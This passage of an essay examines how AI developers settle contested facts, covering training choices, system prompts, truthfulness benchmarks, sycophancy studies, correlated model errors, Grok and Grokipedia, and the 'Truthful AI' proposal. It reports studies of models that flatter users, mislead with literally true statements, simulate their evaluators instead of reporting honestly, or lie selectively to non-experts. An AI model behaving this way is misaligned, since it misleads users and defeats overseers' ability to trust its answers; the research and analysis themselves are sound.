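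An arbiter can also ask several people to judge a claim separately and act only if they all agree. In the study by Allen and colleagues, this rule would have left about half the articles without a verdict, mostly those where a verdict was least secure. The rule would not have prevented Facebook's mistake about the virus if every reviewer had consulted the same scientists. To catch that kind of error, the arbiter has to check what evidence the experts have and whether anyone who disagrees with them has been able to examine it.

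## How AI developers settle what counts as true

A fact-checker can wait for better evidence before ruling on a claim, but a chatbot developer has less freedom to wait because users will ask about the claim anyway and the chatbot will give some reply. That reply depends on decisions the developer made during training and on instructions the developer can change within hours.

Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a contestable question that shows where these decisions occur. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 an hour to $5.05. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, where the minimum stayed the same, and found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. David Neumark and William Wascher later examined restaurants' payroll records from both states and concluded that the increase had reduced employment.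 In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal minimum of $15 would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs, but it gave only a two-thirds chance that the true figure lay between roughly zero and 3.7 million.

### From training text to system prompt

A language model learns by predicting text, so the developer's choice of text affects which claims the model repeats. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled collections it considered high quality. On minimum wages, a filter that favours older textbooks will supply many statements of the standard argument that employers buy less labour when its price rises, while one that favours recent journals will supply more studies that found little or no effect on employment. Engineers who filter billions of pages probably aren't thinking about minimum wages, so they may unknowingly decide which view the model repeats.

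Developers then pay people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Suppose one answer is that minimum wages reduce employment and the other is that the evidence is mixed. If the developer tells raters to choose the more accurate answer, each rater will apply their own opinion about the economics. The developer could instead tell them to follow expert opinion, but would then have to say which experts.

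For some training and most tests, somebody writes a reference answer, which the developer treats as correct. For a yes-or-no question in economics, it could be "yes", "no" or "economists disagree", and whichever the writer picks makes the other two wrong. Even "economists disagree", which looks safest, is a factual claim about economists that new evidence could make false.

People can't read millions of answers, so developers also use AI models as graders. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to flag several kinds of misleading language, including "weasel words", or vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. The grader might well flag a reply that higher minimum wages "may reduce employment in some cases", even though that could be the most accurate short answer. o3-mini matched the majority verdict of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the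 judges hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a ranking system determines which pages they read. A ranking that favours official status would put the Congressional Budget Office near the top. One that favours popularity might put news stories and campaign groups there, and one that favours recency would put pages published that week there.

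The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten the prompt for its model Claude to discourage unsolicited political opinions and require neutral terminology. Somebody has to decide which terms are neutral. "Minimum wage increase" is fair both to people who would say "living wage" and to those who would say "job-killing mandate", but many disputes have no term that both sides accept.

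The transfer argument applies most directly to the system prompt, because a new owner could rewrite it without retraining the model. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it has promised never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders would struggle to check this unless OpenAI showed them the messages, and later management could withdraw the promise.

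### Tests with one right answer

A developer that uses the same source at several of these stages may never notice that source's mistakes. If an encyclopaedia has the wrong date for a treaty, a model trained on it will learn that date, and a test whose reference answers come from the same encyclopaedia will mark that answer correct.

The best-known early test, TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021), has 817 questions that people often get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote true and false reference answers for each question and cited a source. TruthfulQA counts a reply as truthful if it avoids saying anything false. A model that always answered "I have no comment" would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, so informativeness is scored separately.

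TruthfulQA depends on its creators' judgment about which popular beliefs are mistaken. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) reduces this dependence by including only short questions with one undisputed answer. Even so, making SimpleQA Verified (2025), a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, required judgment to reconcile sources that gave conflicting answers.

Later tests keep the restriction. The questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) must have exactly one correct answer, which must be stable over time. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) uses an existing collection of claims fact-checked by people, but keeps only those they labelled as supported or refuted. This excludes claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

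*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions for which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. This rule is reasonable, since the researchers wanted to test whether models could recall facts that were probably in their training data. But a model that correctly contradicted Wikipedia would lose marks.

The minimum wage question could not appear in any of these later tests. Leaving it out is sensible, because a test with disputed answers would mostly measure whether a model agrees with the test's author. So a high score on these tests is not evidence that a model handles disputed questions well.

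Suppose a tester collects 1,000 questions from users and drops the 300 that are contestable. Two models each answer 665 of the remaining 700 correctly, so both score 95%. On the 300 dropped questions, one model describes the state of the evidence fairly 270 times and the other only 60 times, because it usually presents one side as settled. Over all 1,000 questions, the first model would score 93.5% and the second 72.5%. But to calculate those overall scores, the tester would need somebody to rule on which descriptions are fair.

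Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the second model's habit a "consensus illusion", in which a reply reflects a narrow range of views and gives the false impression that people agree. They point out that accuracy usually means consistency with a fixed set of answers, and worry that improving it could make the problem worse. Users who find a model reliable on dates and capitals may stop checking what it tells them about economics. This is plausible, but it would take an experiment to confirm it.

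### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

Rewarding a model for true answers might not make it honest, even if the developer knew the right answer to every training question. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this for a mathematical model of training.

They represent an AI system's beliefs as probabilities. When a question asks for the value of some quantity Y, the answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the system considers no other value more probable, given what it has observed:

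Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′

Here Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability the system itself assigns. Suppose the system assigns a 45% probability that a minimum wage increase reduced employment, 35% that it had no effect and 20% that it raised employment. Under this definition, the system's honest answer is that the increase reduced employment, even though it assigns a 55% probability to that answer being false. The definition covers only the system's best guess, so a system can meet it without telling the user how uncertain that guess is.

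Friedl and colleagues begin by showing that if a system has enough information and is capable enough, its best guesses will always be correct. Its honest answers and the truthful answers will then be the same, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to get honest ones.

Suppose a developer trains a system on 1,000 questions about payroll figures and correctly checks every answer against the records. The system could earn full marks either by reporting its own best guess or by predicting what the evaluator will accept, which Friedl and colleagues call simulating the evaluator. Both methods produce the same 1,000 answers, so the rewards don't distinguish them. This is a problem because the system will also face questions unlike those in training, where the two methods may give different answers.

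The developer then asks whether the minimum wage increase reduced employment. Nobody can look that up, because nobody can observe the same state in the same year without the increase. Suppose the evaluator believes it didn't reduce employment, but the system's model of the economy implies that it did. An honest system will answer that it did, while a system that simulates the evaluator will answer that it didn't.

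Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce a simulator whenever the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, as long as the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, as it could with raters who always trust newspaper summaries of economic research, then every system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances will be a simulator, because it has to reproduce those mistakes.

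The theorem about perfect evaluators shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. A real training method might favour honest reporting, perhaps because it is simpler to learn. The theorem also does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internal workings instead of relying only on its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what a question means. But "employment" could mean the number of jobs or the number of hours, so people in a real dispute about minimum wages might first disagree about the question itself, which their model does not cover.

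OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Training on approval

Developers often reward models for answers that people like, which encourages honesty less than rewarding true answers would. Liang and colleagues tested how this affects a model that has been given the facts. They borrowed the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth.

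In the researchers' main experiment, an AI shopping assistant helped a customer choose among three products. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. Depending on the trial, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. They compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training on user satisfaction.

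| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. The training did not seem to have confused the model about the products. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its statements had come loose from those beliefs. Their measure of this is

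Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between how probable the model considers a statement and whether it asserts it. An honest model scores close to 0. So does a consistent liar, whose statements also depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. A model that says the same thing whatever it believes scores close to 1. The index rose by 0.285 after training.

Paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, became more common, and the harm it did to customers' choices nearly doubled. A grader that checked only for false statements would have missed this.

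The researchers trained small models to maximise immediate satisfaction, while commercial developers combine approval with other signals, so the figures probably overstate the effect in current products. The mechanism could still matter for a question like the one about minimum wages, since users may never find out that a flattering answer was wrong. In the same study, five larger models used weasel words in 36% to 83% of their replies to political prompts.

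### What the developers' rules say

In the first edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) wrote that rules "simply aren't the right tool" for questions about controversial topics. The company has since written many rules for such questions. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the models should generally give context without taking a stance, but they should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

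On topics with several perspectives, the models should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". Those two criteria can conflict, since a popular claim may have little evidence behind it. The rules also don't include a way to tell which kind of question a user is asking. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" resembles OpenAI's example about taxing the wealthy, for which the recommended reply gives arguments on both sides. "Does raising it reduce employment?" is a factual question, but the answer may not be known.

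Anthropic takes a slightly different approach in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), where it says it wants Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". If nine good studies out of ten found that an increase led to no job losses, OpenAI's rule would favour giving that view more space, while Anthropic's, read literally, would give both views equal space. Fortune adds that Claude should be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that its supporters would think the speaker was one of them.

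The companies differ most on official sources. In one of OpenAI's examples, the approved reply criticises conversion therapy by citing what "major medical bodies have found". Google's guidelines for its Gemini app treat medical claims that contradict the scientific or medical consensus as a harm to avoid. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic instead asks for confidence that follows the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies disagree. xAI has gone further in distrusting established sources. In July 2025 it told Grok, in published instructions, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

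Deferring to official bodies makes a model predictable, but it also passes on their errors, including any that a new government introduces. Telling a model to weigh the evidence itself avoids this problem, but its answers then depend more on its own judgment, and therefore on how the developer trained it.

Written rules help only if the models follow them. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) provides an outside check by comparing a company's written rules with its models' answers and with the models' judgments when they grade answers. Even if all three agreed, they could still be wrong on a factual question, such as one about minimum wages.

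### Testing for even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that covered its own models and its competitors'. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Each pair contains two requests for help, written from opposing political perspectives, and an AI grader judges whether the two replies are equally good. The test separately measures how often a model acknowledges counterarguments and how often it refuses.

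| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

All these companies have since released newer models. Even at the time, the small differences meant little, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and other settings varied, as AINews noted. A company that grades its competitors also has an interest in the result, although Anthropic ranked two of them above itself and published its method.

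The choice of grader made little difference. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5's verdicts matched those of Anthropic's own models 92% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 94% for Opus 4.1. Human graders in a similar comparison agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The higher agreement between models makes the scores more repeatable but doesn't make them right, since models trained on much the same text may share the same idea of a balanced answer.

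A model could also get a perfect score for equal treatment while misleading users on both sides. For example, it could invent one study to help a user argue for a higher minimum wage and another to help a user argue against one. Equal treatment is a good standard for essays that users ask a model to write on their behalf, but it is a poor test of whether the model answers correctly when a user asks what is true.

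Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier and said that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its previous models. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objected that the company never defined bias. OpenAI had instead measured particular behaviours, such as voicing personal political opinions or covering a contested topic from one side.

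OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all replies, including recipes and computer code. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics and a tenth of those were biased, 0.01% of all replies would be biased.

### Can a developer decline the role?

OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Most developers would presumably like to avoid adjudicating facts as well, and they have four obvious ways to try.

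A model could refuse to answer. In 2024 Google made Gemini decline questions about elections and suggest Google Search instead. Google still had to decide which questions were about elections, and it sent users to a ranking of sources it also controlled. A refusal can also mislead people. If a model discussed every economic policy except minimum wages, users would get the impression that the subject was unusually dangerous or that nobody knew anything about it. OpenAI's rules list refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible form of steering.

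A developer that wants its model to present both sides of a question has to decide that there are two. Economists' disagreements about minimum wages involve the size of the increase, the type of worker and the state of the local economy, and "yes" and "no" leave out most of this. The developer also has to decide which questions get this treatment. Giving both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead parents into thinking the evidence is divided.

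A developer that defers to an official body still has to choose which one. The Congressional Budget Office's central estimate was that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate more than a million jobs. Britain's Low Pay Commission, which advises the government, has repeatedly found little evidence that the British minimum wage caused significant job losses. Both could be right, since they studied different countries and different increases, but a chatbot that quoted only one would leave a different impression depending on which one it quoted. A developer that had deferred to the CDC on vaccines would also have had to decide what to do when the agency changed its page in November 2025.

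AI developers come closest to declining to decide what counts as true when they let users choose. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction. But the developer still has to write the default, and most people probably never change it.

So a developer can't avoid ruling on what is true, although it can make narrower rulings and explain them. That alone doesn't make it a censor. Answering a question is like publishing a finding, which is the weakest of an arbiter's powers. Mill objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. If a chatbot says that minimum wages reduce employment, the user can still look up Card and Krueger's contrary study in a university library or ask a different chatbot.

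This reply is right about a single answer to a single user, but it is weaker for the ranking of search sources. Ranking resembles a platform's power to reduce a post's reach, because an economist whose work never appears in the results loses readers without learning why. A dominant chatbot could also give millions of people the same mistaken answer.

Chatbots' answers are also harder to contradict than an official page. Doctors could rebut the CDC the day after it rewrote its website, because everyone could read the new text. Chatbots answer in private and word their replies differently each time. An economist who suspects that a model misdescribes the evidence on minimum wages has to question it many times to learn the answer it usually gives, and still can't reach the users who have already received it.

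## Whether competing AI developers check one another

A user who doubts one chatbot's account of minimum wages can ask another chatbot the same question. This is the main reason to think that an AI developer is less dangerous than a ministry of truth. The developer is one seller among many, can't stop its rivals from giving different answers, and should lose users to them if its model is biased.

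Competition can correct a biased AI developer only if a rival gets the answer right, some users notice, and those users prefer the right answer to the one they liked. If any of these conditions fails, the biased developer can keep its users.

### How many people a few firms reach

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, roughly one for every nine people alive. Several rivals report hundreds of millions. Google said in July 2025 that the AI summaries in its search results reached more than two billion people a month. Most of those people never chose an AI system. The summaries appeared when they searched for something, so competition between chatbots is a weaker check on these summaries.

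Far fewer people use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

In the survey, 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is higher among chatbot users (44%) than non-users (17%). In the 27 markets where the survey asked about links, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. By their own account, then, more than half of these users don't often look at the source, and people tend to overstate how often they check.

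These figures don't show the whole public obeying an arbiter. They may understate chatbots' influence, though, because questions about vaccines or wages often aren't about news. Switching chatbots is quick and often free, so even a very large developer could quickly lose users who had a reason to leave.

### Rivals that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. If the models had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have chosen the same one a third of the time. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models shared many errors even when they had different makers and designs.

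Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would fool people too. The answer key for the question collection also contains some mistakes. If two accurate models both gave the true answer to a question with a wrong key, they would be counted as sharing an error, which could explain part of the pattern among accurate models.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to a claim that models give nearly identical replies to open-ended requests. The original researchers had compared replies to one prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity they found arose because the replies answered the same question. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and the paper leaves open whether the claim is right.

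The highest correlations may be the least informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that measure, two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have a correlation of 1, because they would make the same error on each toss. Some of the measured correlation therefore reflects only the unpredictability of events.

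*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they judge which of two answers is better. Errors by leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as errors by different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). Errors by a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, correlated at only 0.07.

Suppose one model gives a second opinion on another's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each model gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model repeats, on average, 10 of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average number of shared mistakes is 1,000 × (0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9).

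| Correlation between errors | Mistakes both models make | First model's mistakes that a comparison reveals | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 84 | 2.0% |
| 0.42 | 48 | 52 | 5.3% |

At 0.42, a user who checks the first model's answers against the second's will miss almost half of the first model's mistakes. Neither developer loses users over these mistakes, because a user who switches gets the same wrong answer. The agreement also misleads careful users, who now have two sources for that answer. A weaker model whose mistakes are independent of the first model's may be a better check than a strong one that makes the same mistakes.

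Asking more models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%).

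The errors that competing developers' models share likely come partly from training on much the same text and partly from similar methods for making models agreeable and helpful. A bias from either source could spread through the whole industry without any firm losing customers over it.

### Different owners, different answers

Models differ more visibly on political questions. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a 2025 study that gave 100 standard prompts to ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice. The prompts covered Kosovo's independence, the Yugoslav wars and disputed territories such as Crimea and Cyprus. Mehmeti's team entered each prompt in a new chat, checked the answers for accuracy and measured how similar they were in meaning.

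Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best and often gave similarly worded answers, especially on Kosovo, although China does not recognise Kosovo as a state. Alice refused or evaded the most questions and was the least accurate on sensitive ones. When the team asked three of the questions in English from six Balkan countries, Alice sometimes replied in Russian and sometimes refused to answer.

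The country of origin therefore mattered a lot for one model and surprisingly little for another, at least on these topics. DeepSeek's results might have been very different if the prompts had concentrated on Taiwan. Models from the same country can also disagree. Computer scientist Tijl De Bie's team compared models' values and found that Google's Gemini favoured progressive values, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. De Bie told PsyPost that choosing a model means choosing "a particular ideological lens".

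Grok is also the best-documented case of an owner changing a model's answers, because its instructions kept becoming public. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and the company started publishing its prompts.

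Grok's July instructions told it to distrust the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. The company deleted posts, withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised, saying a software update had brought back old instructions.

xAI fixed each problem within days, which is faster than most official bodies correct themselves. Embarrassment is a likelier reason than lost customers, since the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million for xAI within a week of the Hitler posts. However, the department gave similar contracts to three rivals and had presumably negotiated them earlier. Grok answers in public on X, so thousands of people saw the replies and could compare them. A chatbot that answers in private could drift for much longer, particularly if the change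 were subtle.

### A rival to Wikipedia

On 27 October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that 56% of the articles its researchers collected were adapted from Wikipedia, with an average similarity of 90%. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, a tiny fraction of its citations, while Wikipedia cited neither. However, the reliability ratings came partly from Wikipedia's editors, so Grokipedia was judged partly by its competitor's standards.

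Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four AI models judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7%. In both encyclopedias, the bias they found mostly favored the politicians. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to the economic right, and Wikipedia's to social liberals.

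All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference. Because models share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be. The judges also disagreed about how much bias there was, with DeepSeek rating 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The prompt's definition of neutrality resembled Wikipedia's policy, but removing it changed few ratings in a smaller test.

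Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, instead scored each sentence in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians for whether its author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republicans had a biography that read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with only about half of Democrats. Wikipedia reports, for example, that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

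The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians got more liberal biographies there, so Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' leanings on both sides instead of favouring one party. They found no extra shift for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent heavily. Their software can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it, so a longer account of a conservative's views could score as conservative without taking his side.

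Competition gave readers a second encyclopedia, and researchers could compare the two line by line because both are public. On these measures, competition has not yet given readers a more neutral encyclopedia. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so one developer's mistakes can turn up in another's answers.

### Accuracy or agreement

A market rewards accuracy only if customers want it and can recognise it. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, might attract more customers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, even though the validation could harm their judgment. According to *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update within days of releasing it in 2025 and said that it would rely less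 on short-term user feedback.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results were less worrying. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy, and asked which way they leaned. Some of them then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it also told people things they hadn't considered. The conversations still narrowed the gap between people who had started on opposite sides by about a fifth.

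When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, that effect nearly vanished. People also rated the chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. Tests of 54 other models found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. Perhaps people enjoy some flattery and already get as much as they want.

Few of those decisions involved anyone's political identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that questions that do may be different. On X, users who ask Grok for fact-checks are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats.

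A similar split appeared even when people had money at stake. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one, knowing that accurate answers would earn them more. Republicans were still more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, and 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

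This doesn't necessarily mean that they valued agreement above truth. A Republican who thinks most chatbots lean left may choose Grok because he expects it to be right. But the market then rewards chatbots that look accurate to people who share his politics, and he has no reason to change his mind unless he later learns the correct answers.

### A model for each camp

If people sort themselves this way and developers train on their feedback, the models may diverge. Törnberg and colleagues tested part of this by training pairs of identical open models on simulated feedback. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. After training, the copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model.

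They then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Each model has a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), and after each round it changes as follows:

new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the old position, f is the average view of the model's audience, η is how strongly the developer follows feedback, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back to the centre. If the audience stayed the same, the model would settle at ηf ÷ (η + λ). With the simulation's main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it would settle five sixths of the way from the centre to its audience's view. Raising λ to 0.05 would stop it halfway. In the simulation the audience also changes, because a model that shifts right attracts more people on the right, so small initial differences can grow.

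Törnberg and colleagues don't claim that this is happening. They made the feedback far more partisan than any real developer's is likely to be, and nobody has shown that users respond to the particular differences such training creates. Companies could also prevent it by training on feedback from the whole population. When the researchers did this with both copies of a small model, the share of differing answers fell from 31.9% to 3.8%.

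Separate AI models for different camps would appeal to anyone who fears official arbiters. The political economist Andrew Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that they would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. Someone who took control of one model would reach only its users. But people would lose much of what Mill wanted from free discussion if each camp heard the other side only from its own chatbot, whose developer would have an incentive to present that side weakly. That may be tolerable for disputes about how to live, but it would be worse if two models gave parents different accounts of whether a vaccine is safe.

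One company's model could also power fact-checkers for both the left and the right, so anyone who compared the two would be consulting the same model twice. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) turned a single OpenAI model into a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker by changing its instructions and the outlets it could search.

The camps could form even among users of a single chatbot. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred from a user's earlier statements. One company could therefore serve everyone while giving each side different answers, and its users would have no rival brand to alert them to the difference.

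Törnberg and colleagues suggest that developers might need to share reference data or standards, since each can balance only its own audience. They acknowledge that someone would have to decide whose preferences set the common target. If every developer trained on the same pool, Republicans and Democrats would get more similar answers, but an error in the pool would reach every model, and users could no longer catch it by asking a second chatbot.

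## Proposed truthfulness standards for AI and their critics

If competing chatbots make the same mistake, their makers may not lose customers over it, so some researchers propose that outsiders judge AI systems against a common standard of truthfulness. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was a detailed early proposal.

They feared that a company could use AI to lie to millions of people at once, choosing the falsehood most likely to work on each person. The system could tell experts the truth and lie only to people who know little about a subject, so that nobody able to expose the lie would hear it.

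The proposed standard would apply only to AI systems, not to human speech. Its proponents thought it could be stricter than the laws on human lying, which often require an intent to deceive that software may not have. Society also loses less by denying a chatbot the freedom to lie than by denying it to a person. And evaluators could record everything a chatbot says, which would be intolerable surveillance of a person.

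### Why the proposal targets truthfulness

Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty as the standard for AI, partly because an inspector can't easily find out what an AI system believes. A developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system whose workings nobody can interpret. Honesty still looks like a fairer demand in one respect, since nobody can avoid every mistake.

A developer could also satisfy an honesty rule by changing the system's beliefs. Suppose a travel company's chatbot sells more insurance when it tells customers that foreign hospitals turn uninsured tourists away. If the company trains the chatbot to believe this, the chatbot can repeat the falsehood and remain honest. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion".

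Systems with many parts pose another difficulty for a rule against lying. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false. She hasn't lied, but the company has misled the public, and a truthfulness rule would hold it responsible. Evans and colleagues also decided against a rule based on harm, because tracing what a statement led people to do takes a lot of work, and victims of deception often don't know they were deceived.

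The drawback is that whoever enforces the standard becomes an official arbiter of truth.

### Negligent falsehoods

Since no evaluator knows every truth, Evans and colleagues would penalise only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

Evaluators would decide whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using all the evidence they have, including any that emerged after the system made the statement. They would also decide whether a comparable system could have recognised the problem at the time. They would compare the system with others because a developer could otherwise escape blame by releasing a weak one.

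In one version of the negligence test, human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold, such as 0.4.

| What the chatbot tells a customer | Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, although its label mentions only one type | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negligent |
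| The hat is pure cotton, although the manufacturer has secretly changed the fabric | 0.1 | 0.9 | False but not negligent |
| A new fabric works better than the old one, as tests unknown to the benchmark systems confirm | 0.9 | 0.2 | Not negligent |

The comparison protects developers from blame for errors that no system could have avoided, but it can also excuse errors that every system makes. Evans and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that evaluators could build their own comparison systems. That may not be enough, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

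Evans and colleagues wanted penalties to rise steeply for serious falsehoods. One formula they suggest for how negligent a statement is

(1 − accuracy)<sup>a</sup>

where a larger *a* gives more weight to plain falsehoods. If *a* is 1, four statements with an accuracy of 0.75 count as much as one with an accuracy of 0. If *a* is 4, the one false statement counts 64 times as much as the other four together.

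For ambiguous statements, they would score each reading and weight it by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. Suppose a chatbot had written the Singapore article's sentence about "a rising proportion" of professionals losing their jobs. If 60% of readers understood it in a way that scores 0.1 and 40% in a way that scores 0.9, the combined score would be 0.42, just above the threshold in the hat example. Under Singapore's law, a statement counts as false if any reasonable reading of it is false.

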